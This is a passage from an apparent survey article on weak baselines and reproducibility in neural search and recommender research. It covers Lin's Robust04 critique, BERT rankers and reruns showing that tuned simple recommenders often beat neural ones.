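They trained five models from MatchZoo, a widely used toolkit, using only relevance judgements from Robust04, and chose $\alpha$ for each model on topics outside the test group.

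| System | AP |
|---|---|
| Tuned BM25 with RM3 | 0.3033 |
| with CDSSM | 0.2995 |
| with DSSM | 0.3026 |
| with KNRM | 0.3036 |
| with DUET | 0.3051 |
| with DRMM | 0.3152 |

Only the gain from DRMM was significant (p = 0.0032), and it stayed significant after a correction for testing five models. In the paper that introduced it, DRMM had raised a BM25 baseline from 0.255 to 0.279. Its gain over the stronger baseline was about half as large, which is a fairly good result for additivity.

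DRMM is also the model closest to keyword search. It represents words as vectors, with similar vectors for words used in similar ways. For each query word, it measures the similarity to every word in the document and counts how many similarities fall into each range, with exact matches at the top. A small network turns these counts into a score. This is like BM25's word count with partial credit for related words, and the network has little to learn. DSSM and CDSSM instead compress a whole query and a whole document into vectors meant to express their meaning. Yang and colleagues suggested that the judgements for 250 topics may be too few to train models that match by meaning.

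Strictly, their conclusions apply only to MatchZoo's versions of these models. But *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) describes a 2020 study by Yates and others that tested more models with completely different code and again found that most of them couldn't beat tuned keyword search on this collection.

### Objections

In his article, Lin answered several objections he expected. One was that he had given the neural models too little data, since search companies train them on enormous logs. He accepted that training on such logs probably works, but academics can't check the results, and he called models that depend on the logs unscientific. He also argued that a model that really captures meaning shouldn't need the logs, because neural networks had improved many language tasks without them.

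Another objection was that neural rankers can always be put on top of a strong baseline. Lin replied with the evidence on additivity from 2009 and 2016. He added that many neural rankers work only when blended with BM25, and that BM25 often gets most of the weight.

Lin had also tested only one collection, Robust04. He agreed that more experiments were necessary, but Robust04 has some of the most complete judgements available, and he doubted that models that failed there would do much better elsewhere.

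The objection Lin took most seriously was that new approaches deserve time to develop before they outperform existing ones. Existing methods may have reached a local maximum, where small changes no longer help and real progress requires starting somewhere else, probably with worse results at first. Lin called this a valid argument and cited language modelling as a precedent. When researchers introduced it to search in the 1990s, it wasn't clear that it beat BM25, but it gave the field new ways to think about ranking. Lin objected to neural papers that reported a win, and said he would have no complaint about ones that admitted to falling short of the best results and offered insight instead.

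### Lin's proposals

Lin's most forceful proposal was that conference chairs ban weak baselines. Besides the changes to calls for papers and review forms mentioned earlier, he wanted senior reviewers to verify other reviewers' comments on baselines, and chairs to compare decisions across papers so that all were held to the same standard. He pointed out that conferences already police plagiarism and double submission, and that chairs could add this check without new powers. A rule imposed by chairs would also solve the collective action problem that had held back EvaluatIR.

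He also wanted a leaderboard that runs code. Researchers would submit their whole system as a Docker image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, and the leaderboard would run it on hidden test data. This would fix EvaluatIR's technical gap and prevent people from tuning on the test topics.

Lin recommended that everyone build their baselines on Lucene through Anserini, his group's toolkit. He had an interest in its adoption, but the toolkit was free and included the scripts that produced his results.

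Finally, Lin proposed a "back to basics" research programme on tuning. The best single setting of BM25 with RM3 scored 0.3020 on Robust04. An oracle that picked the best setting for each topic would score 0.4402. Nobody could reach that score in practice, because the oracle uses the relevance judgements and partly benefits from chance, but Lin took it as a sign that old methods could still be improved a lot.

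### BERT

Google released BERT in October 2018, two months before Lin's article appeared. BERT is a neural network that Google trained on a very large amount of ordinary text, with tasks such as filling in missing words. Other researchers could download the trained network and fine-tune it for their own problems.

The first application of BERT to ranking came in January 2019, on MS MARCO, a large public collection of Bing search queries and passages from web pages. Systems were scored by MRR@10, which gives a query 1 point if the first relevant passage is at rank 1, 1/2 at rank 2, 1/3 at rank 3 and so on, and 0 if none is in the top ten. On January 2, the best system on the leaderboard scored 0.281. On January 7, Nogueira and Cho's BERT ranker scored 0.359. Microsoft's own BM25 baseline scored 0.165. That baseline was a bit weak, as Anserini's BM25 scored about 0.02 higher, but this difference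 is small compared with the 0.19 gap between Microsoft's baseline and the BERT ranker.

MS MARCO has a huge training set, however, and Lin's doubts concerned collections like Robust04. Within weeks, his own group tested BERT on Robust04 in *Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval* (Yang, Zhang and Lin, 2019). They had to get around two problems. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or word fragments), and many news articles are longer. The judgements also mark a whole document as relevant without showing which part is, so it isn't obvious what to train on.

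To solve this, they fine-tuned BERT on short texts, using judgements for 225 topics from a TREC tweet search task. Then they split every news article into sentences, had BERT score each sentence against the query, and blended the three highest scores with the article's keyword score. This raised AP from 0.3033 to 0.3278 (p < 10⁻⁷). The comparison used the same topic groups and the same tuned baseline that had outscored Paper 2.

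In *Cross-Domain Modeling of Sentence-Level Evidence for Document Retrieval*, Akkalyoncu Yilmaz, Yang and colleagues (2019) extended the method with a larger version of BERT and more training data.

| System on Robust04 | AP |
|---|---|
| BM25 with RM3, default settings | 0.2903 |
| BM25 with RM3, tuned | 0.3033 |
| Best run at TREC 2004 | 0.333 |
| Larger BERT, fine-tuned on tweets | 0.3435 |
| Record from 2009 (several systems merged) | 0.3686 |
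| Larger BERT, fine-tuned on MS MARCO, then tweets | 0.3697 |

The new score beat a ten-year-old record. The margin is tiny, but the record came from a combination of systems, and the group also found significant gains on two newer news collections. The official baseline for the larger BERT was RM3 with default settings, because nobody had tuned RM3 for the newer collections. That makes little difference here, since BERT still leads the tuned version by 0.066.

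Two other groups reported similar results in 2019, but neither compared its system with RM3. *Deeper Text Understanding for IR with Contextual Neural Language Modeling* (Dai and Callan, 2019) split documents into overlapping 150-word passages and gave each document the score of its best passage. With short title queries, this method scored 0.469 on nDCG@20, and the paper's best baseline scored 0.427. Yang and colleagues' tuned RM3 had reached 0.4514 on the same collection. The setups differ, so the comparison is rough, but more than half of the reported lead may have come from leaving out RM3. The lead over RM3 was much larger with full-sentence queries: Dai and Callan's system scored 0.529, and Lin and colleagues report 0.4307 for RM3.

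### What pretraining supplied

Earlier neural rankers already used some pretraining, because their word vectors came from large text collections (Yang and colleagues used vectors trained on three billion words of news). But each word had the same vector in every sentence, so "bank" was the same in "river bank" and "bank deposit". The network had to learn everything else from the relevance judgements, including how words combine and what makes a text an answer to a query.

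BERT is pretrained to compute a new vector for each word from all the words around it. *CEDR* (MacAvaney, Yates and colleagues, 2019) shows how much this matters by keeping three older rankers and changing their inputs. The table gives nDCG@20 on Robust04. The last column is for rankers that also use BERT's overall representation of the query and document.

| Ranker | One vector per word | BERT, not fine-tuned | BERT, fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with BERT's judgement |
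|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNRM | 0.3871 | 0.4318 | 0.4858 | 0.5381 |
| PACRR | 0.4043 | 0.4200 | 0.5135 | 0.5150 |
| DRMM | 0.3040 | 0.3194 | 0.4135 | 0.5259 |

The first column probably understates the old models' performance, since Dai and Callan got 0.422 from DRMM on the same collection. The final scores are still far above any earlier scores from these rankers, and well above tuned RM3.

One of their examples is a query about restraining population growth. The word "curb" means "restrain" in a relevant document, but it also appears in an irrelevant document about street construction. BERT's vectors matched the query more closely to the relevant sense.

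BERT also finds relevant text that shares no words with the query. For the query "international art crime", the sentence it scored highest in one relevant article described armed robbers taking Renaissance paintings from a gallery in Zurich. In a thesis that Lin and colleagues describe, Akkalyoncu Yilmaz tested this more systematically by deleting every sentence that shared a word with the query before BERT scored the document. AP fell to 0.3101, but this was still significantly better than the 0.2903 of keyword search alone. The remaining gain must have come from matching by meaning.

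Dai and Callan found that BERT also benefited from grammar. It worked better with full questions than with keywords, and removing small words and punctuation from the questions lowered nDCG@20 from 0.529 to 0.503. For "Where are wind power installations located?", BERT linked "where" to the "in" of "in Germany", two words that keyword systems usually discard.

Pretraining might not deserve all the credit, because more training data became available around the same time. *Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT* (2019) calls the release of large public datasets just as important as BERT itself. Lin and colleagues report that on MS MARCO, BERT barely beat BM25 after fine-tuning on 20,000 labelled examples and did worse than BM25 with fewer.

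But more data can't be the whole explanation. Dai and Callan trained BERT and two older neural rankers, including DRMM, on the same Robust04 judgements and used them to reorder the same documents, and BERT clearly performed best. The version fine-tuned only on tweets also reached 0.3435 without any data from a search company, which was the condition Lin had set. Pretraining seems to have let rankers learn more from the same labelled data, and also learn from labels on a quite different kind of text.

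### The recantation

Lin withdrew his doubts in *The neural hype, justified!*, which he wrote for the December 2019 issue of the newsletter that had carried the original article, and which went online in 2021. He wished to "publicly recant my heretical beliefs" and marvelled at how much had changed in a year. According to Keyaki's summary in *情報検索コミュニティにおけるニューラルネットワーク* ("Neural networks in the information retrieval community"; 欅, 2022), Lin credited BERT and related models with large and real improvements, and thanked Google for giving away the code and the trained networks.

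He did not need to retract his measurements. The 2018 models still lost to tuned RM3 on Robust04, and the 2020 replication found the same thing after BERT had arrived. But any inference from those models to neural ranking in general turned out to be wrong, because a loss to a baseline is evidence about particular models, trained on the data and at the time they were.

The result can even depend on one choice of training set. When Akkalyoncu Yilmaz and colleagues fine-tuned the larger BERT on MS MARCO alone, it scored 0.3028 on Robust04, slightly below tuned RM3. The later thesis traced much of the problem to MS MARCO's passages being longer than the single sentences BERT had to score. Shortening the passages raised the score to 0.3300. A group that had trained only on the full passages might have concluded that BERT, too, couldn't beat keyword search.

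The claim that new approaches need time was partly right. MacAvaney and colleagues built their best system by putting BERT into KNRM, a ranker that had added almost nothing to tuned RM3, so the earlier work on KNRM was of some use. But Akkalyoncu Yilmaz and colleagues got nearly the same nDCG@20 (0.5325) by adding up sentence scores, without any of the older neural rankers. The decisive advance came from language processing, and search researchers might have benefited from it just as quickly if they had published fewer neural rankers in the years before.

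The argument for patience also doesn't justify a weak baseline. A group can publish an immature method, report that tuned RM3 still beats it, and explain why the idea is worth pursuing. Lin had said he would welcome such papers. The tuned baseline didn't slow work on BERT either. Lin's group already had the baseline, the topic groups and the scripts, and could show within three months of the first BERT ranker that the gain on Robust04 was real.

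## 2019 to 2021: neural recommenders rerun against simple methods

In 2019, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reran seven recent neural recommenders and found that six of them often lost to very simple methods, a result similar to Lin's 2018 finding about neural search. Their design was stricter than Lin's in one respect, because they ran the neural methods themselves, using the original authors' code, data and measures. Lin had compared his tuned baselines with scores published in other people's papers.

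### Choosing the papers

The group went through the 2015 to 2018 proceedings of four leading conferences on data mining, search, the web and recommendation. They kept the 18 long papers that proposed a deep learning method for the top-n task and measured the accuracy of its lists or rankings.

A paper then had to pass two tests to count as reproducible. Its code had to work with minimal changes, and at least one of its datasets had to be available, along with either the original training and test split or enough detail to recreate it. If something was missing, the group wrote to all the authors and waited 30 days. Seven of the eighteen papers passed. Only one of the seven papers from RecSys, the field's own conference, was among them, though these numbers are too small to compare conferences. Nobody outside the original teams could check the other eleven papers, so the results below are not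 direct evidence about them.

### The simple methods

The group's seven baselines included the popularity baseline and the item-based and user-based nearest-neighbour recommenders described earlier. Two others were item-based recommenders that compare the items' own attributes, such as the words in an article, either alone or combined with users' choices.

The remaining two, P3α and RP3β, are less familiar. They treat the data as a network linking each user to the items they chose, and take a three-step random walk from a user to one of their items, then to someone who chose that item, then to one of that person's items. Suppose Ana has watched films A and B, Ben has watched A and C, and Cleo has watched B, C and D. Starting from Ana, the walk reaches C through Ben with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125 and through Cleo with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.083, for a total of 0.208. It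 reaches D with probability 0.083, so P3α recommends C first.

P3α raises the probability of each step to the power α (the example uses α = 1). RP3β also divides the score by the item's popularity raised to the power β, which helps obscure items. Two people have watched C, so with β = 2 its score falls to 0.208 / 2² = 0.052, and D moves ahead.

For each baseline with settings to tune, the group tried 35 combinations on each dataset. The first five were random, and a search program chose the rest based on the results so far. The number of neighbours ranged from 5 to 800 and the shrink term from 0 to 1,000. Lin tried far more combinations when tuning RM3.

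### Seven reruns

The table gives one or two results for each neural method. Recall@50 is the share of a user's hidden items that appear in the top 50.

| Neural method | Dataset and measure | Neural | Best simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | CiteULike-a, HR@5 | 0.807 | 0.823 (RP3β) |
| MCRec | MovieLens 100K, precision@10 | 0.308 | 0.333 (item neighbours) |
| CVAE | CiteULike-a, recall@50 | 0.077 | 0.184 (neighbours, choices and content) |
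| CDL | CiteULike-a, recall@50 | 0.054 | 0.214 (neighbours, content only) |
| SpectralCF | MovieLens 1M, recall@20 | 0.184 | 0.291 (RP3β) |
| NeuMF | Pinterest, HR@5 | 0.702 | 0.711 (RP3β) |
| NeuMF | MovieLens 1M, HR@5 | 0.549 | 0.492 (RP3β) |
| Mult-VAE | Netflix, recall@20 | 0.263 | 0.220 (RP3β) |

CVAE and CDL did beat the simple methods on some datasets when the lists had 100 items or more. The original evaluations used lists of 50 to 300 items with no explanation for those lengths, and few people look through 300 recommendations.

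NeuMF clearly beat the simple baselines on MovieLens 1M, a widely used set of film ratings. The group therefore added SLIM, a linear method from 2011 that learns the similarities between items by regression instead of computing them with a fixed formula. Once tuned, SLIM scored 0.559 and beat NeuMF.

Mult-VAE was the only neural method that beat all the simple baselines in every configuration, by 10% to 20%. Its advantage over SLIM, a linear model from 2011, was much smaller and depended on the measure. On the Netflix data, Mult-VAE was ahead on recall@20 (0.263 to 0.255), but the two nearly tied on nDCG@100 (0.3756 to 0.3745), the measure for which the group had tuned SLIM. SLIM was slightly ahead on nDCG@20.

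### Collaborative Memory Networks

The case of CMN shows how a tuned baseline can change a result and how hard it can be to rerun someone else's experiment. The model, proposed in *Collaborative Memory Network for Recommendation Systems* (Ebesu, Shen and Fang, 2018), is roughly a neural version of the user-based nearest-neighbour method. To predict whether a user will like an item, CMN learns how much weight to give each of the other people who chose it. It then combines the result with separate vectors for the user and the item.

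Their test mixes each user's hidden item with 100 random items the user never chose, and has the recommender rank all 101. A random order would give a hit rate (HR@5) of 5/101, or about 0.05.

| HR@5 | CiteULike-a | Pinterest | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *As reported in 2018* | | | |
| Item neighbours | 0.699 | 0.574 | 0.155 |
| CMN | 0.793 | 0.728 | 0.602 |
| *As rerun in 2019* | | | |
| Popularity | 0.180 | 0.167 | 0.543 |
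| Item neighbours | 0.812 | 0.697 | 0.382 |
| User neighbours | 0.821 | 0.689 | 0.351 |
| RP3β | 0.823 | 0.702 | 0.351 |
| CMN | 0.807 | 0.687 | 0.420 |

CiteULike-a, a dataset of academic papers that people saved to an online library, is the clearest case. CMN scored slightly higher in the rerun than in 2018, so the group hadn't weakened it. But the item-based baseline's score rose by 0.113, more than CMN's original lead of 0.094.

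With about 5,500 users, chance can easily move a hit rate by half a percentage point, so the item-based method's new lead of 0.005 means little. RP3β's lead of 0.016 is more convincing, and it also led on nDCG@5, by 0.711 to 0.667.

The 2018 baseline had no shrink term. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues also complained that Ebesu and colleagues gave no information about how they had tuned the baselines. This is a bit harsh, because the paper does describe a search over five vector sizes and three strengths of regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting). But a nearest-neighbour method has neither setting, and the paper lists no values tried for the settings that such a method does have.

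The Pinterest result is weaker evidence against CMN. The published score of 0.728 would have beaten every baseline in the rerun, and CMN lost only because it scored 0.687 this time. The two teams may have trained the model for different lengths of time, since the paper doesn't give the number of training passes.

### What popularity reveals about Epinions

On Epinions, a former product review website, CMN beat the neighbour and random-walk methods, but recommending the most popular products to everyone scored higher still, at 0.543 to CMN's 0.420. Ebesu and colleagues hadn't included a popularity baseline.

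The likely explanation is that a few products on Epinions received a large share of the ratings. The Gini index measures this concentration on a scale from 0, when all items are equally popular, towards 1, when a few items receive nearly all the interactions. It was 0.69 for Epinions and 0.37 for CiteULike-a.

The test makes this imbalance matter more. A hidden item is something a user chose, so it tends to be popular. The 100 items mixed in with it come from a catalogue of almost 140,000 products with fewer than five ratings each on average, so most are obscure. A recommender can often find the hidden item by picking out the popular products, without using any information about the user.

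Nearest-neighbour methods do badly on such data because they have too little to compare. In the 2018 results, doubling the list from five items to ten raised the item-based method's hit rate only from 0.1549 to 0.1555, which suggests that it had no useful score for most hidden items.

CMN's advantage may have come largely from favouring popular products. The products it recommended were on average 8% to 25% more popular than those the baselines recommended. Ferrari Dacrema (2020), in *An Assessment of Reproducibility and Methodological Issues in Neural Recommender Systems Research*, adds that CMN's recommendations across all users covered only 55% of the products, while most of the personalised baselines covered 78%. Across the three datasets, CMN did better against those baselines where popularity was more uneven.

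The 2019 paper says that the group reproduced CMN's results on all three datasets, but the thesis corrects this. The original split of the Epinions data wasn't available, and the group couldn't reproduce CMN's published score of 0.602 on a new split. The published score is higher than the group's 0.543 for popularity, but without a popularity score on the original split, it's impossible to tell which would have won there. When the group ran Epinions again for the thesis, CMN reached 0.470 and popularity 0.549. Popularity beat CMN in both reruns, but the safest conclusion is that a hit rate of 0.6 on Epinions is poor evidence of personalisation, since a list that ignores the user gets more than 0.5.

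### The larger study

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019; final journal version January 2021) extended the group's work to two more conferences, bringing the total to 26 papers, 12 of them reproducible. The group also tried 50 settings per baseline and added stronger baselines, including SLIM and matrix factorisation. Matrix factorisation gives every user and item a short vector and scores a pair by multiplying their vectors. The group trained 41,000 models, which would have taken one cloud machine 253 days.

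Eleven of the 12 neural methods lost to an older or simpler one. Methods such as nearest neighbours and random walks were enough to beat eight of them, and beating the other three took a linear model or matrix factorisation. "Lost" usually means on most datasets, because several neural methods won on one. DMF, for example, had a hit rate of 0.782 on Amazon film ratings, compared with 0.735 for the best baseline.

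Mult-VAE was again the exception, but only on one of its two datasets. The group also tested EASE, a linear model from 2019 with a single setting to tune. EASE beat Mult-VAE on nine of 12 measurements, but it wasn't available as a baseline when Mult-VAE was published in 2018.

The larger study also found errors unrelated to the baselines. A neural network trains in repeated passes over the data, called epochs, and its accuracy varies from one epoch to the next. Researchers should use separate validation data to decide when to stop training. In at least six of the 12 papers, the code chose the stopping point using the test data, so chance variation raised the reported scores. Some programs took the best value of each measure from a different epoch, so no single trained model had all the scores in the paper.

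Other errors were in the test data. On the MovieLens data released with the paper, SpectralCF's recall@20 was 50% higher than the best baseline's. But item popularity differed so much between the released training and test sets that a random split would almost never have produced them. When the group split the data again using the method the paper described, SpectralCF did no better than recommending the most popular items. In another paper's grocery dataset, the test was meaningless for 8% of users because it contained either only the correct answer or no correct answer.

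The strangest case was DELF. On Amazon music ratings, its hit rate at 10 was 0.744, nearly twice the best baseline's 0.376. The DELF paper had divided the data by date, and 52% of the test items never appeared in the training data. DELF learns only from users' choices, so it had no information about those items, but it tended to rank them near the top, which raised its hit rate. After the group removed them, DELF scored 0.331 and matrix factorisation scored 0.371. A reader who saw only the first scores would have thought DELF was a breakthrough, and better tuning of the baselines would not have exposed the problem.

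### Was the comparison fair?

The group tuned the baselines for each dataset but mostly kept the neural methods' published settings. The obvious objection is that this looks like the reverse of the fault they had found in other people's papers, where the baselines were tuned less carefully than the new methods.

Their defence is that the original authors had already tuned the neural settings on the same data and had a strong incentive to do it well. If a paper reports that a method beats nearest neighbours on a dataset, using the paper's own best settings is a fair way to check that claim.

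Ferrari Dacrema admits in the thesis that this may not be enough. Authors whose methods already far outperform a weak baseline have little reason to keep tuning, and might have found better settings had they faced a stronger one. But if some authors chose their settings on the test data, as they did with the number of epochs, the published settings would make their methods look better than they should.

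Retuning everything would have settled the question, but Ferrari Dacrema estimated that it would take about three years of computing on a graphics processor, or up to 15 years with repeated runs to test for significance. Much of the published code also made it hard to change the network's design. The group retuned one method, SpectralCF, because its test data was faulty, and it still lost.

Even testing the same number of settings for each method isn't clearly fair. On MovieLens 1M, NeuMF takes four hours to train and SLIM takes four minutes, so a researcher could try about 60 SLIM settings in the time it takes to try one NeuMF setting. Ferrari Dacrema suggests giving each method the same computing time instead, which would favour the simple methods even more.

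The two studies show that most of the published comparisons gave no good reason to prefer the neural method, which is a narrower claim than their titles may suggest. They can't show that the neural methods would still lose after equal tuning, especially when the gap is as small as NeuMF's 0.702 against 0.711 on Pinterest. Better tuning seems unlikely to close the much larger gaps for CDL and CVAE on CiteULike-a.

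### Replies from the original authors

After the 2019 paper came out, NeuMF's developers responded by sending Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues a new configuration, with settings outside the original ranges and slight changes to the training. The group reported that this improved NeuMF slightly but didn't change the conclusion. They acknowledged that better configurations may exist for all the neural methods but said that finding them wasn't their aim.

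Other exchanges were less conclusive. The group couldn't reproduce NeuRec's published scores, and NeuRec's developers tried to help but couldn't explain the difference. They said by email that they had trained for many epochs and reported the best values on the test set. The group also asked SpectralCF's developers about the odd test data and got no explanation. Overall, Ferrari Dacrema counts 23 papers that the group inquired about. The group received replies about 11 of them, and in three cases the reply solved the problem.

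The thesis also mentions a more general criticism, that strict evaluation could close the field to new ideas, which is the same worry as the local maximum argument that Lin took seriously. Ferrari Dacrema agrees that a new idea can't be expected to beat methods refined for decades, but thinks the field should keep its accuracy tests strict and value other merits too, such as speed or recommendations that are easier to explain.

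### How a weak baseline spreads

A poorly tuned baseline also affects later papers. In the 2018 results for CiteULike-a, NeuMF had a hit rate of 0.763 and the item-based nearest-neighbour method had 0.699. A researcher would reasonably take NeuMF as the method to beat and might drop nearest neighbours. But in the rerun, the tuned item-based method reached 0.812. By then the literature would contain a newer neural method that beat NeuMF, and readers could not tell that both might be worse than the dropped method.

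For example, CDL appeared in 2015, and the CVAE paper used it as its main baseline two years later. The rerun confirmed that CVAE was better. Its recall@50 on CiteULike-a was 0.077, 42% higher than CDL's 0.054. But both neural methods scored well below a simple comparison of the articles' content, which reached 0.214.

NeuMF spread much further, becoming a baseline in most of the later neural papers in the study. At least three of them copied its settings from the original paper, even though they used different datasets or tests. This can weaken the baseline each time, because the best settings for one dataset may be poor for another. Four of the 12 papers reported using default settings for some baselines.

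Tuning a single neural baseline can take days or weeks, so researchers who compare a new model with five of them either need a lot of computing power or copy settings without checking them. Baselines are also hard to check against earlier results. The 12 papers used 18 datasets, ten of which appeared in only one paper, and they differed in how they divided the data, how many random items they mixed in and which measures they reported.

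Adding one simple non-neural method doesn't necessarily help. Ebesu and colleagues had included nearest neighbours, but in a version so weak that it made CMN look better. Even well-tuned nearest neighbours would not have revealed the problem with NeuMF on MovieLens 1M, where only a linear model beat it, and on Epinions the best baseline was popularity. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues therefore recommend baselines from several families, all tuned for the dataset being used. The thesis also proposes a shared collection of datasets, with ready-made training and test splits and tuned baseline scores, so that researchers wouldn't each have to repeat the work.

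## 2019 to 2026: why tuning recommender baselines stayed unsolved

The shared set of tuned baselines that Ferrari Dacrema proposed helps only if somebody tunes them well. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) showed that this is difficult even for matrix factorization, a well-known method that represents users and items as vectors.

### MovieLens 10M and the Netflix Prize

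In rating prediction, a system guesses how many stars a user will give a film. MovieLens 10M, a set of ten million film ratings, was a popular test of this task. Papers that used it followed good practice, since the data were public, the protocol was simple, and many papers reported standard deviations. Between 2013 and 2017, new methods lowered the best reported root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of the typical size of a system's mistakes, from 0.7815 to 0.7634.

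But papers had reported baseline results of 0.8256 for RSVD and 0.803 for Biased MF, which are essentially the same method, matrix factorization trained by gradient descent. That gap is larger than four years of reported progress, so Rendle and colleagues reran the old methods.

| Method | RMSE in earlier papers | RMSE as rerun in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, gradient descent | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
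| Matrix factorization, Bayesian | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| MRMA, the best new method (2017) | 0.7634 | not rerun |
| Bayesian version with dates and viewing histories | none | 0.7485 |

The Bayesian version averages over many plausible sets of vectors instead of settling on one. Papers had ranked it among the worst methods on this test, and it now matched the best. Its lead over MRMA is only 0.0001, which is a tie. The last row is a clearer win, and it uses ideas that were about ten years old. (Those models also knew which films each user had rated in the test set, though not the ratings. Removing this information made the results slightly worse.)

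To get this result, the group tried only eight combinations of settings for gradient descent (four strengths of regularisation and two learning rates), in a range that had worked on earlier data. They also used vectors of up to 512 numbers. Knowing which settings to try seems to have mattered more than trying many.

Much of that knowledge came from the Netflix Prize, a public contest that ended in 2009, when a team cut the RMSE of Netflix's own system by 10%. Results for plain matrix factorization kept improving during the contest. One early RMSE on the public test data was 0.9094, and later teams reached 0.8985 with the same basic model. That gain of 0.011 came only from running a known method better, and it was slightly more than the contest leaders gained in the year before the 2008 progress prize, when they went from 0.8712 to 0.8616.

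Rendle and colleagues attribute the difference between the Netflix Prize and MovieLens 10M to incentives. Netflix contestants moved up the leaderboard by tuning old methods, but researchers who did the same on MovieLens 10M had nothing to publish, because journals and conferences want novelty. The usual safeguards didn't catch the poorly tuned baselines either. The MRMA paper reported a standard deviation of just 0.0004 for its Bayesian baseline, but this figure only measures how much the score varies within one setup, which in this case was a bad one.

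"On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines" (2019) acknowledges that MRMA and the other new methods might also improve with more careful tuning. It gives the unusual advice that researchers should stop running lots of baselines from scratch and instead compare their methods with scores that many people have already tried to improve on a standard benchmark. This works only if such scores exist.

### Multiplying vectors or feeding them to a network

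Rendle returned to the subject in 2020 with three other researchers, this time on the top-n task. NeuMF, the neural recommender that had become a standard baseline, belongs to a family called neural collaborative filtering. Matrix factorization combines a user's vector and an item's vector with a dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so (0.5, 2) and (1, 3) give 0.5 + 6 = 6.5. Neural collaborative filtering replaces the dot product with a small network that learns how to combine the vectors, and that could in principle learn a better way to do it.

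*Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* (Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) recounts that the 2020 study concluded the dot product was the better choice once both were properly tuned. It also describes two similar cases. In 2022, Rendle and others found that iALS, a form of matrix factorization from 2008, was still competitive with much newer models if its vectors had thousands of numbers, while most papers allow 64 or 128. In 2024, Milogradskii and others found that BPR, from 2009, could match several of that year's leading models.

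A baseline can also be weak because its software leaves out part of the method, which tuning cannot fix. Hidasi and Czapp examined six third-party versions of GRU4Rec, a neural recommender, and found that many lacked features of the original.

### Ranking against 100 random items

Another dispute concerned how CMN was tested. Its original evaluation had ranked each hidden item against 100 random ones instead of the whole catalogue. Researchers had used such shortcuts since at least 2008 to save computing time. Krichene and Rendle, among others, showed that scores computed this way, called sampled metrics, can rank recommenders in the wrong order.

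Suppose a catalogue has 10,001 items. Recommender A puts the hidden item in 5th place for 40% of users and in 5,001st place for the rest. Recommender B puts it in 301st place for everyone. If users see only the top ten items, A shows the hidden item to 40% of them and B shows it to none.

Suppose the hidden item is ranked against only 100 random others. With B, 300 of the 10,000 other items score higher than the hidden one, so only about three of the 100 will, and the hidden item lands in the top ten for more than 99% of users. With A, it still lands there for about 40% of users, but for the rest about 50 of the 100 score higher. B therefore has the better sampled hit rate, even though it is useless as a recommender. This example is extreme, but small samples in general can barely distinguish 5th place from 50th, a difference that decides whether a user ever sees the item.

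Better tuning doesn't help here and may make things worse, because a researcher who tunes on sampled scores could choose settings more like B's.

### The best of 35 settings

*Everyone's a Winner!*, a short 2023 paper by Shehzad and Jannach, addressed unequal tuning. As Benigni and colleagues summarise it, almost any model can win, depending on how much effort goes into tuning each one.

Simple statistics show why. Assume that two methods are equally good, and that each setting's score is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. The researcher tries one setting for the baseline and $n$ for the new method, then reports the best score on the same data used to choose it. The expected lead of the new method, in standard deviations, is

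$$E_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is the probability of a value below $x$. The last column below shows what this means if recall averages 0.200 with a standard deviation of 0.010.

| Settings tried | Expected lead (standard deviations) | Expected best recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 |
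| 5 | 1.16 | 0.212 |
| 35 | 2.11 | 0.221 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.222 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 0.230 |

When the new method is tried with 35 settings and the baseline with only one, the new method scores about 10% higher without being any better. The baseline would win only one in 36 experiments, since its single score has to be the highest of 36 equivalent draws. The first few settings raise the best score the most, so trying even five for the baseline would remove more than half the expected gap.

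Some of these assumptions are generous. Real settings aren't independent draws, because search programs concentrate on promising regions. A method's default setting may well be better than a random one, and real scores have a ceiling. A careful researcher also chooses settings on validation data and reports the result on separate test data. If validation and test scores are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the expected lead on the test data shrinks to $2.11\rho$ standard deviations. The lead vanishes if the settings differ only by luck, because $\rho$ is then zero. If some settings really are better, the lead survives, but it still comes from the tuning and not from the method.

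Many researchers don't use separate data for tuning. Benigni and colleagues cite a review by Sun and others in which 37% of the papers tuned their settings directly on the test set. The formula also accounts only for the number of settings a researcher tries, so it can't represent a search limited to vectors of 64 numbers when the method needs thousands.

### BARS

The most ambitious attempt to share the tuning work was BARS, a public benchmark and leaderboard. Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *BARS*, argued that earlier projects had supplied data, software or results without connecting them. For every score, BARS aims to supply seven things:

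- the dataset
- an identifier for the exact split into training and test data
- the evaluation protocol
- the model's code
- its settings
- the log of the training run
- the results

The team ran more than 8,000 experiments on over 70 models, using more than 15,000 GPU hours. They calculated all the top-n scores on the full catalogue, which avoids the problems with sampled metrics.

On the Amazon Books data, SLIM, from 2011, had the highest recall@20 at 0.0755, followed by item-based nearest neighbours, from 2001, at 0.0736. LightGCN, a popular neural model from 2020 that treats users and items as a network, scored 0.0411. The old methods did less well on other datasets, such as Gowalla, which comes from a social network where people shared their locations. There, item-based nearest neighbours scored 0.157 and LightGCN 0.183. A researcher who tested on only one of these datasets could conclude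 that either item-based nearest neighbours or LightGCN was better, depending on the dataset.

One weakness of BARS is that the scores for 17 of the 32 models in its main top-n table, including LightGCN, come from earlier papers. Zhu and colleagues checked that the evaluation settings matched, but they didn't control how much tuning the earlier authors had done. They invited other researchers to send in better settings but offered no prize, unlike the Netflix competition, where contestants improved matrix factorization in roughly this way.

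### Intent-aware recommenders

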